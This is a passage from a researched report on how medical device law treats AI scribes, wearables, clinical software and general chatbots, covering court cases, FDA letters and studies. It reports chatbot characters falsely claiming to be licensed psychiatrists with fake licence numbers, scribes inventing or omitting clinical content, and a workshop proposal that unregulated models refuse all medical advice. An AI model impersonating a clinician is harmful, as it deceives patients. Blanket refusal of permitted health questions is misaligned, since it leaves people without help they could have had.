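| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts | 286 |

An error counted as serious if, left uncorrected, it could have changed the patient's diagnosis or care. Because a note has many sentences, even small percentages amount to about one serious invention in every five notes and nearly two serious omissions in every three notes. These figures come from 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, some of which performed much worse than others, so they don't describe a finished product. The team reported that its improvements brought serious errors below published rates for human note-takers.

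In another 2025 study, Erin Palm and colleagues at Suki, an American scribe company, had both AI and doctors write notes from recordings of 97 outpatient visits. Reviewers who did not know which notes were which found invented content in 31% of the AI's notes and 20% of the doctors'. They rated overall quality almost equally, at 4.20 out of 5 for the AI and 4.25 for the doctors, and more often preferred the AI's notes. Doctors do not normally write notes from a recording, so their error rate in a busy clinic could differ. Both studies come from companies that sell scribes.

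British evidence from 2026 is less precise. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the patient body Healthwatch England found scribes making these errors. If the errors were in final records, clinicians had not caught them when checking. Stanciuc also reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. That is hard to reconcile with the registry's requirement that its first 19 suppliers show class I registration.

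The new guidance relies mainly on clinicians to check the notes, which works better for some errors than for others. A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit has a good chance of noticing a drug that nobody mentioned. An omission, such as a diagnosis left off Version B's list, is harder to spot. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* also reports experts' concern that some scribes discard sound before transcribing it. If a patient's remark disappears at that stage, comparing the summary with the transcript will not reveal the loss.

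None of this shows that class I status made notes more accurate, since suppliers could get it without independent testing. The loss of incident reporting is more serious. A hospital that sees a scribe confuse two drug names once may blame a noisy room, but a regulator that receives the same report from ten hospitals can recognise a fault. The college has asked for systems to detect harm, and NHS England could provide one without classifying scribes as devices, for example by requiring suppliers to report serious errors to stay on the registry.

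HSSIB opened an investigation into hospitals' use of AI scribes on 6 August 2026, partly because it lacked confidence that existing reporting routes would detect new risks from AI. It will examine how scribes have contributed, or might contribute, to patient harm, and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. NHS England is already preparing to support wider use of scribes, starting with outpatient clinics.

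## Disputes over a wearable, two European apps and an FDA guidance

Most makers choose a category for their product without public objection. When somebody does object, the resulting letters and judgments show which arguments worked and how long the product stayed on sale during the dispute.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

WHOOP sells a screenless fitness band. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates wearers' blood pressure daily from their heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

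FDA officials met WHOOP twice in May 2025. The company argued that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat disease, and that the statutory exclusion for healthy lifestyle software applied. FDA rejected both arguments in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July.

FDA's main argument was that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the maker never mentions diagnosis. The agency had already cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels don't mention diagnosis. WHOOP's feature gave a daily range instead of a live reading, but FDA did not think this changed the feature's intended use.

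FDA treated WHOOP's claims and design as supporting evidence. The company had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and told users that higher blood pressure might be a sign of poor sleep. The app also showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. FDA did not think WHOOP's disclaimers outweighed this evidence, and some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

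FDA also denied that the feature was low risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who has hypertension. If a doctor then measured a high value, the doctor might attribute it to nervousness about being in a clinic and delay treatment, which could lead to a stroke or heart attack. This argument is serious because hypertension often has no symptoms. FDA's other argument on risk, that it already regulates products of the same type, is weaker because it would make it hard for any function to leave device law once FDA had started regulating it.

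The letter surprised some observers. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called FDA's approach aggressive and noted that less than a month earlier Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said he would like all Americans to use wearables.

FDA warned WHOOP that it might seize the product, seek an injunction or impose fines. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that WHOOP had refused to disable the blood pressure feature. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, later wrote that many experts had told the company that removing the feature was the only way forward.

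The experts were wrong, because in January 2026 FDA's revised wellness policy allowed blood pressure estimates under certain conditions. On 17 June the agency closed the case with its *Closeout Letter* (2026), which cites the new policy and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, one change was to the boundaries on the dial, so that users would not think the feature was classifying their blood pressure clinically.

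FDA and WHOOP did not resolve their legal argument. FDA said it does not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", but it did not concede that the feature falls outside the definition of a device. Its decision covers no other WHOOP product and no later modification. FDA also did not explain in the closeout letter why a falsely low reading was no longer a serious concern. The new dial boundaries may discourage people from diagnosing themselves, but they don't make the estimate more accurate.

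WHOOP apparently sold the feature throughout the dispute, which lasted 13 months from its first meeting with FDA.

### Philips and the French certification rule

WHOOP wanted to stay outside device law. In the leading European case on software, the maker wanted to be inside it.

In November 2014 the French government issued a decree requiring national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Besides meeting safety requirements, the software had to show prices, support prescribing by generic name and disclose who had funded its development. Philips France and Snitem, the trade association for French device companies, asked France's highest administrative court to annul these rules. They argued that at least some prescribing software was a medical device with a CE mark, and that EU law bars member states from creating extra obstacles for such devices.

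The French government replied that Philips's ICCA program did not meet the definition of a medical device and so needed French authorisation, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advocate General Endorses MEDDEV Guidance on Classification of Software Programmes* (2017).

The French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered it in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*. In *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe the judgment as the Court's first decision on whether software can qualify as a device by itself.

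The first of the two conditions the Court examined was a specifically medical purpose. The Court held that software has such a purpose if it detects contraindications, interactions and excessive doses by comparing a patient's own data with the drugs a doctor is considering. Software does not meet this condition if it only stores patient data, names the generic version of a drug, or displays the contraindications from the manufacturer's leaflet.

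The second condition was the software's effect on the body. The French court asked whether a prescribing program fell outside the definition because it does not act directly on the patient's body. The Court of Justice held that direct action was not required. EU lawmakers had added software to the definition in 2007. Most of that software works only through the person who reads its output, so the addition would have achieved very little if devices had to act on the body directly.

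When a program contains both kinds of function, only the modules that meet the definition need a CE mark, and the maker has to identify the boundaries between modules. Once a module has the mark, a member state can't require a second certificate for that function. France therefore couldn't apply its certification scheme to the prescribing check, though the ruling presumably left it some freedom to regulate a separate module that only displayed prices.

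The Court interpreted the directive that came before the MDR, but its reasoning remains in the MDCG's guidance. The judgment came three years after the decree, and the French court then had to apply the ruling.

### A competitor's case against Dermanostic

A German dispute was about classification. OnlineDoctor and Dermanostic both let patients photograph a skin problem, fill in a questionnaire and receive an assessment from a dermatologist. DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit* reports that both companies had applied for a contract to provide online dermatology for Techniker Krankenkasse, a German public insurer.

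Dermanostic had declared its app class I, so no notified body had reviewed it. OnlineDoctor asked the Hamburg courts for an interim order to keep the app off the market until it was certified in class IIa or above. German unfair competition law lets a company sue a rival that breaks rules on market conduct. Taylor Wessing (2024) explains that the ban on selling a device without the correct assessment is one of these rules, because a company that certifies itself gains an advantage over competitors who pay for outside review. The consultancy OpenRegulatory estimates the auditors' fees alone at €40,000 to €80,000.

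OnlineDoctor's own product was also in class I at the time. It had launched in 2021 under the old directive, and transition rules, which did not protect Dermanostic, allowed OnlineDoctor to keep selling it while working towards a class IIa certificate.

On 10 January 2024 the Hamburg regional court decided that class I was sufficient for Dermanostic's app. The Hamburg appeal court overruled it on 20 June 2024 and required class IIa or above. The appeal court had also issued an order on the status of a dermatology app on 22 September 2023, apparently at an earlier stage of this dispute (*Report Produktrecht*).

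Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Dermanostic argued that its app only passed information from the patient to the doctor, without evaluating or analysing it. The law firm CMS gives the fullest account of the court's reply in *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*.

The court held that software can "provide" information without generating it. The photographs and answers were usually the dermatologist's only basis for a diagnosis, and distinguishing simple from more sophisticated kinds of providing would create uncertainty. The court also noted that the app did more than pass on messages. The patient's earlier answers and own guess about the problem determined which questions the app asked next, and so affected what the dermatologist learned.

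The court also rejected Dermanostic's argument that software belongs in class IIa only if it significantly increases the patient's risk compared with a visit to a doctor. It reasoned that the MDR's aim of a high level of health protection ruled out a narrow reading of Rule 11.

One step in the court's reasoning looks doubtful. MDCG's guidance applies Rule 11 to diagnostic software, including programs that analyse brain images. The court, however, thought that software which makes diagnoses itself comes under Rule 10, on active diagnostic devices, and that Rule 11 must therefore cover software that does less.

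A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* raises several other objections. The patient provides the information and the app only forwards it, which doesn't in itself make a misdiagnosis more likely, since the dermatologist can ask for a better photograph. A notified body also can't prevent a doctor from misreading a good picture. DocCheck quotes a dermatologists' association circular about a consumer test in which a doctor working through Dermanostic mistook a melanoma for a benign lesion. If the picture was clear, certifying the app would not have prevented that mistake.

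OpenRegulatory objects that the court's reading would turn a doctor's fax machine, WhatsApp and Microsoft Word into medical devices. This goes too far, because Rule 11 applies only to software that already qualifies as a device, and these products have no medical purpose. But the objection raises the question of whether Dermanostic's app had a medical purpose. OpenRegulatory notes that MDCG's guidance lists telemedicine systems as communication software outside device law, and says that neither the court nor Dermanostic mentioned this. In *Snitem*, the Court of Justice also excluded software that only collects and transmits data.

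The court barely discussed whether the app was a device because both companies accepted that it was. The law firm CMS suspects that Dermanostic wanted device status to help it get paid by public insurers and compete for their contracts. A company that wants device status can hardly argue in court that its product isn't a device, even if that is its best defence.

The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), an association of German digital health companies, complained that the court had ignored the issue. Julian Braun, a member of its board, observed that doctors already use paper questionnaires when making diagnoses, and argued that the ruling would make it harder to collect the same information digitally. The comparison is fair for a fixed list of questions, but less so for a questionnaire that changes with each answer.

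The court's order covered the Dermanostic app with the stated purpose of "asynchronous examination" of skin changes. DocCheck reported that after the ruling, Dermanostic continued to offer the app as a self-certified class I product for improving "patient management". The company had apparently reworded the app's stated purpose without changing its class.

The app later moved to a higher class anyway. Dermanostic declares its web app to be class IIa in its *Gebrauchsanweisung* (2026), the instructions for use dated 20 May, and declares the same class for its mobile app in *Medical Device*. The stated purpose now includes "structured collection of medical information", which is close to the appeal court's description of the app.

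German law allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim proceedings of this kind. Courts elsewhere in Germany can still interpret Rule 11 differently.

### The petition against FDA's 2022 guidance

The fourth dispute was over guidance that FDA issued in September 2022. On 6 February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, filed a citizen petition asking FDA to withdraw it. Anyone can send the agency this kind of formal request.

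The coalition had helped create the law it was relying on. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) recounts that the coalition formed in 2012 and proposed that FDA not regulate decision support software that showed doctors how it reached a recommendation. Any mistake would then be a matter of medical practice, which American states oversee. FDA declined, so the coalition went to Congress, where its efforts contributed to the exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act.

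In the petition, the coalition argued that FDA was trying to do an "end run around" that act and was regulating the practice of medicine. It also objected that the final guidance differed materially from the draft released for comment. It wanted FDA to accept that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and still be excluded, and that software is not automatically a device because it is used for an urgent decision.

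Bradley Merrill Thompson, the coalition's lawyer, said the petition also gave companies "legal cover" to follow their own reading of the statute while claiming to act in good faith. That protection was weak, because a pending petition doesn't stop FDA from sending a warning letter.

Not every company wanted the guidance withdrawn. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions, were among those that found its clarity helpful. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition for its withdrawal, arguing that the guidance disregarded the constitutional right to free speech (BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

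In March 2023 FDA told the coalition that it needed more time. It denied the petition in January 2025 and defended its 2022 position, then relaxed part of that position a year later in the new guidance. *Stranger Things*, a post on the Health Law Advisor blog, finds the reversal ironic. The blog belongs to Epstein Becker Green, Thompson's law firm.

The coalition got part of what it wanted on single recommendations through enforcement discretion, but almost nothing on urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revised guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

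It is hard to say how much the petition contributed to the change. FDA rejected the petition on the merits, and the change came under a commissioner who wanted to cut regulation.

### Who can challenge a category

| Dispute | Who objected | Who decided | What mattered most | Time in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHOOP | FDA | FDA | The blood pressure reading, then a new policy and changes to the product | 13 months |
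| Philips | The maker and its trade association | EU Court of Justice | Checking drugs against a patient's data | 3 years from the decree |
| Dermanostic | A competitor | Hamburg appeal court | Collecting the information for a diagnosis | At least 9 months |
| 2022 guidance | An industry group | FDA | A change in FDA policy | Nearly 3 years |

In the three product disputes, function mattered more than the maker's wording. WHOOP's disclaimers failed because a blood pressure reading has an obvious medical use, and Dermanostic could not rely on calling its app a messenger. Philips won because its program compared a patient's data with a prescription. Claims matter more under the British guidance on AI scribes, since one advertisement can make a summarising tool a medical device. The difference may come from the products, because a consultation summary, unlike a blood pressure reading, has an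 ordinary clerical use.

Companies could still respond by changing a product's wording or design after a dispute had started. WHOOP adjusted a dial and its labelling, and Dermanostic rewrote its purpose statement. Both kept selling products that did much the same as before.

Countries differ in who can challenge a product's regulatory category. In the United States, only the government can enforce the device statute. A company that had paid for FDA clearance of its own blood pressure monitor could complain to the agency about WHOOP, or sue over misleading advertising, but it could not ask a court to order WHOOP into the right category. German law gives competitors that power, which the law firm CMS calls a sharp sword and unusual by international standards.

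Competitors are useful enforcers of device law because they understand the product and can afford lawyers, but they choose their targets for commercial reasons. DocCheck suspects that OnlineDoctor was using device law to hurt a rival for the same contract. The appeal court may still have been right about Rule 11, but a competitor has no reason to sue over a badly tested app that isn't taking its customers.

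No patient brought any of these four cases. Patients usually reach court only after an injury, when they sue for damages.

These disputes are a biased sample, so they can't show how often makers choose the wrong category. Each one involved a well-known product, a valuable contract or an organised industry, and each depended on a question that reasonable lawyers could argue either way. An obvious mistake by a small company may never reach a judge, because nobody notices it or the company gives in at once. If WHOOP had dropped its feature after the first meeting with FDA, FDA would probably not have sent a warning letter.

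## General-purpose models used for diagnosis

Version C of the imaginary application, which tells patients whether to go to hospital, is a medical device in the United States, the EU and probably Great Britain. A patient could instead type the same symptoms into a general chatbot that runs on the same language model. The answer might be identical, but the chatbot may not be a device, because its maker doesn't offer it for medical use.

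### The rule for models with no medical claim

The British regulator, the MHRA, set out when a language model counts as a medical device in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. According to its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and does not claim it has a medical use. The model probably is a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it for a medical purpose, or if the developer claims it has one.

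EU law works similarly. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (2024) explains that a tool is a medical device if its maker claims a specific medical function for it and it uses an algorithm to give advice relevant to diagnosing or treating a disease. The article adds that some chatbots on sale in the EU claim to give patients medical advice and are probably illegal. In the United States, Rachel Sher of the law firm Manatt told Law360 that a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's purpose is to give medical advice or more general guidance.

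Software is not a medical device merely because it can diagnose. Otherwise, every capable language model would be a device, including one that a company uses only to draft contracts. The developer of each model would need clinical evidence for every disease it could discuss. But the rule also means that a model can become much better at diagnosis, and many more people can rely on it, without any change in its category.

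OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) estimates that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The figure includes questions about diet and exercise, so it doesn't show how many people want a diagnosis. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for clinical decisions, despite the models' disclaimers against doing so.

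Doctors use these models too. In 2024 Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors and found that 20% used generative AI in their practice. Of those who described how, 28% used it to suggest possible diagnoses. Models have improved a lot since then, so the share is probably higher now.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after FDA relaxed its policies on decision support and wellness products. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, then ask, for example, how their cholesterol is changing or what their latest blood test means. OpenAI said in the announcement that the service is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it.

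At first OpenAI offered the service only to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI did not explain the exclusion in its announcement. Device law, European data protection rules, or both may have contributed to the decision.

Harvard-based writers Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that OpenAI's disclaimer should not exempt its service from device law. FDA can infer a product's intended use from evidence other than the maker's statements, such as the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, and OpenAI knows that people ask about their symptoms. Martin and Peile regard the lack of guardrails against diagnosis as a deliberate design choice.

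It seems too broad to classify a general-purpose model as a medical device because its developer knows that people use it for diagnosis and has no guardrails to stop them. Search engine companies also know that people look up their symptoms and don't stop them, but few people would call a search engine a medical device.

The product OpenAI built gives FDA better evidence. More than 260 doctors gave feedback on the model's answers over 600,000 times, and according to the announcement, this shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Software that reads a person's records and symptoms, then judges how soon that person should see a doctor, does much of what Version C does. OpenAI can't use the exclusion for decision support here, because one of its four criteria requires the user to be a health professional.

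OpenAI could reply that explaining a test result is education, and that its service leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. FDA changed its position on WHOOP's blood pressure feature, which suggests that the outcome would be uncertain.

### Enforcement against chatbots

FDA has largely left chatbots of this kind alone. Mondaq's *States Confront Oversight of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*, a legal commentary on a Pennsylvania lawsuit from May 2026, reports that its writers had not yet seen any FDA enforcement or specific guidance on medical chatbots.

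Pennsylvania instead used medical licensing law against Character.AI, an app in which people talk to customisable characters. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, one of these characters posed as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a state court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. The state also wants a preliminary injunction. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

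A state that relies on the licensing statute does not have to prove that the app is a medical device, and a court can issue an injunction without evidence that anyone was hurt. But the court will have to consider whether a company practises medicine when a fictional character in its app pretends to practise it.

Character.AI is not the only such app. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, which identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter picked or created a doctor character, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporter was looking for this behaviour, so the test can't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

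A licensing case also depends heavily on the chatbot falsely claiming to be a doctor. Such a case would be harder to bring against a chatbot that suggests the same diagnosis without that claim, although a Florida man's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence through ChatGPT (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

### Whether instructions can keep a model outside device law

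A developer could try to solve the problem by telling the model to give only advice that device law excludes. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this approach in "Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output", published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025.

The team wrote cases in which a clinician enters information about a patient, asks for advice, and asks for more as the patient's condition changes. They gave the cases to the models GPT-4 and Llama-3. The instructions drew on FDA's guidance and included one or several examples of answers that would keep software outside device law. Because a language model can answer the same question differently, the team ran every combination five times and recorded the proportion of answers that met FDA's description of a device.

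Even when given the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a wide range of clinical settings, most often in emergencies. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. But both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter, which only a trained clinician should do.

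The study measured outputs, and an output alone does not make a product a device. The team also used the guidance that FDA replaced in January 2026. The new version is more lenient about single recommendations, though it still treats most urgent advice as a device function. Both models are now old, and a current model might follow the instructions much better, so the result is a reason to test each new model rather than assume it will fail.

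In an emergency, the answer that keeps a model outside device law can differ from the one that keeps its user safe, so it is unclear whether developers should want a model to follow FDA's examples. A model that followed them perfectly would avoid giving a specific, urgent instruction to someone whose companion had just collapsed. Weissman points out that several of the device-like answers, such as advice to perform CPR or give naloxone for an opioid overdose, matched what bystanders are supposed to do.

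### The same model with and without a patient

Good answers to written cases also don't guarantee that patients will benefit. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine.

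| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group on either question. Some did not tell the model about important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant did not include it in the final answer. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

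The participants were acting out a scenario, and real patients know their own symptoms better. Newer models may also ask better questions before they answer. Still, the models already identified conditions well, and much of that ability was lost in conversation. A stronger model would close the gap only if it were also better at getting information from worried people and giving them clear advice.

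This is a good argument for categorizing uses, as IMDRF does, rather than models. If a regulator had classified these models by their performance on written cases, it would have relied on a figure of about 95% that doesn't reflect what happens when patients use them. HealthBench, OpenAI's own test for ChatGPT Health, also leaves out the user. It grades the model's responses against criteria written by doctors, but doesn't measure whether users understand those responses.

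A category based on use also leaves a gap, because it applies only once someone claims the use. The company that sells Version C claims that patients can use it at home, so it must show that the product works for them there. The developer of the general chatbot makes no such claim, so device law does not require anyone to test it in a study like the Oxford one, however many patients consult it.

### What a British workshop made of the boundary

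The AI Airlock is an MHRA sandbox, where the regulator and companies work through problems with real products. On 5 February 2026, it brought together regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives to discuss where a language model's intended purpose ends. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records their views and states that it is not an MHRA policy position.

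The participants discussed two companies. Tortus makes an ambient scribe, which was then a self-declared class I device, and wanted to know at what point documentation becomes diagnostic support. Numan, a digital healthcare provider, has a health coach called Nu that runs on a language model. The company treats Nu as a wellness product but planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results.

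Participants thought that Nu might cross the boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it did. OpenAI, a much larger American company, also advertises ChatGPT Health for explaining blood tests. It had launched that feature outside Britain a month before Numan, a small British company, was asking its regulator about it.

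The workshop looked for words in a purpose statement that usually signal a medical purpose:

- verbs such as "diagnose", "screen", "assess", "estimate", "prescribe" and "alleviate"
- words for a condition, such as "disease", "disorder", "syndrome" and "abnormality"
- descriptions of outputs such as a dosage change, a change of treatment or a prediction of risk linked to a condition.

Whether wording counts as medical depends on its context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but participants felt it could become medical advice when the user is taking medicine for obesity. They also found it unclear whether telling someone "you have low iron" differs from telling them "you are anaemic". Product names can create the same difficulty, so participants advised companies not to give a non-clinical tool a name such as "Clinical Companion".

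Participants also distinguished between a model that outputs "You may have this disease" and one that outputs "You have this disease". They thought the second was likely to be a device and the first was not, because the first leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is hard to defend. Under MHRA's own guidance, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to count as direct diagnosis when lay people use a product, and "you may have" is a fair description of an indicative diagnosis. Chatbots also tend to hedge, so a developer could avoid device status under this test without making the advice any safer.

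The group considered a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient when the product's behavior contradicts it. It suggested technical limits, such as restricting the model to certain topics, switching off diagnostic answers, or sending users to a professional when their question may indicate a serious problem.

Guardrails on a regulated or carefully limited product could push people towards one that nobody has checked. If Nu refuses to discuss a blood test, for example, the user can paste the same result into a general chatbot that has no such restriction. Participants recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice altogether.

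That recommendation would remove the unfair competition, but the MHRA could not enforce it against software that isn't a device. The recommendation could also leave people worse off if they have no doctor to ask. The worry about displacement is plausible, but the workshop produced no data on how many users switch, and a company that sells a restricted product has an obvious interest in raising it.

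For products near the boundary, participants suggested that the maker publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how the maker prevents new functions from being gradually added. MHRA would not enforce these statements, but they could still be useful because a hospital or a competitor could compare them with what the software does.

One warning from the discussion of Tortus was that as a scribe becomes more accurate, clinicians may trust it more and stop reading its notes carefully. This weakens human checking, the main safeguard, just as the remaining errors become harder to notice. Five months later, MHRA cited clinician review in its guidance as one reason for leaving most scribes outside device law.

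### How UpDoc fitted a language model into an existing category

A company can also avoid the boundary problem by using a language model for a narrow task inside a device. UpDoc makes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. FDA received the app's 510(k) submission on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced on 25 June 2026 that the app was the first cleared software device to use language models to communicate with patients.

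FDA's clearance letter and the attached summary, FDA (2025), show how the app works:

1. A doctor or other healthcare provider sets the treatment plan. It includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports blood glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, speaking or chatting. A connected glucose monitor can also send readings.
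3. A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from those data and the provider's rules.
4. The app gives the patient the instruction, and keeps a record for the provider.

The language model does not set the dose. Unless the provider chooses otherwise, one adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20%, so a patient on 20 units could go no higher than 24. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes a patent with the same separation, in which the language model manages the conversation and turns it into structured data, while a clinical algorithm sets the dose.

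UpDoc does not diagnose. If a patient reports a symptom that the provider's plan covers, the app follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or telling the patient to get medical help. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A general chatbot would probably discuss the symptom and suggest possible causes.

This narrow design let UpDoc use an existing category. The app had the same intended use as d-Nav, an older insulin calculator in class II, so the company could cite d-Nav as its predicate. It differed mainly in its voice and chat interfaces, symptom recording and some extra safety features. FDA has warned that generative AI may fail this comparison because it raises different questions of safety. UpDoc's technology passed, presumably because the new part collects information and the calculator still makes the recommendation.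 A chatbot that chose insulin doses by itself would have had no obvious predicate.

UpDoc needed no clinical testing. The evidence consisted of software and cybersecurity tests and studies in which patients and healthcare providers tried the critical tasks. This is reasonable for the calculator, which applies rules a provider has already approved, but less reassuring for the conversation with the patient. If a patient says a reading was 120 and the app records 220, the calculator will correctly apply the rules to the wrong number. The limit on dose changes reduces the danger, but neither of FDA's public documents gives an error rate for spoken or typed entries. Neither document mentions a language model either, so hospitals can't learn from them how FDA assessed the model.

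The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five kinds of permitted change, such as new insulin products, extra languages and new data entry methods. After any change, the dosing logic must still be deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. Readings imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly. None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model. If the supplier withdrew the model, UpDoc would have to determine whether the replacement needed a new submission.

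The example is encouraging for companies that can define a task this narrowly, but it offers little to a company whose selling point is that patients can ask anything. Version C would be much easier to test if it adopted fixed triage rules and used the language model only to collect symptoms. However, a patient with an unusual complaint would repeatedly run into situations the rules don't cover, and the app would tell them to see a doctor.

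### When a hospital adapts a general model

A hospital might buy access to a general model, connect it to its patient records and instruct it to list likely diagnoses for each new patient. The developer would still be making no medical claim, but the hospital would in effect have built its own Version B.

According to MHRA's 2023 statement, a model that someone has adapted or directed to a medical purpose is likely to be a medical device. The manufacturer is therefore most likely to be whoever combines the model with other software and gives it that purpose, which may not be the company that trained it. The manufacturer has to show that the whole product is safe, including any component it didn't build. MHRA expects many open-source models to count as "software of unknown provenance", meaning components whose development the manufacturer can't fully document. It admits that compliance may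 be difficult, but it doesn't exempt anyone.

*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* identifies a related problem in the EU, where the MDR requires manufacturers to define, estimate, reduce and keep monitoring a device's risks in relation to a particular purpose. A general model fine-tuned for one medical task can still do many other things, so its manufacturer can't easily list what might go wrong. FDA has suggested that model developers could give it confidential files on their models, which would help with the missing documentation (Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026)).

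Being the maker does not always bring a manufacturer's full duties, because device law treats products that hospitals make for themselves more leniently:

- In the EU, a hospital can make and use its own device without a notified body. It must meet the MDR's general safety requirements, run a suitable quality system, publish a declaration and justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity.
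- In Great Britain, device law mostly applies when a maker places a product on the market, so a tool that stays within one hospital trust generally falls outside it. NHS standards on clinical safety still apply.
- In the United States, FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they create or alter software only for their own professional practice and don't promote it to others. How far this covers a large hospital system with thousands of staff is less clear.

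Lawmakers wrote these exceptions for hospitals that adapt equipment to unusual patients. They suit language models poorly, because an engineer can now write a page of instructions in an afternoon and create a diagnostic tool that the hospital can use on every patient it admits. The tool may never go through an outside review. In the EU, it would also seem to fall outside the high-risk category in Article 6(1) of the AI Act, because that category depends on assessment by a notified body. It would still be high-risk if it fell within a separately listed use, such as emergency triage.

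A doctor who asks a public chatbot about one patient has not made a medical device. The chatbot's regulatory category stays the same, and the doctor remains responsible for the decision. A hospital's position changes when it builds this use of the chatbot into its own system. It changes again if the hospital offers that system to another hospital, because it would then be hard to distinguish from any other software company.

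### The AI Act's duties for model makers

Unusually, EU law also places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, whatever customers use the models for. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required a developer to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

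The Act places additional duties on developers of the most powerful models, which it treats as posing systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

None of this requires a developer to measure how accurately its model diagnoses disease. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, so widespread bad medical advice could arguably qualify. But the EU's code of practice for these developers focuses on other dangers, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

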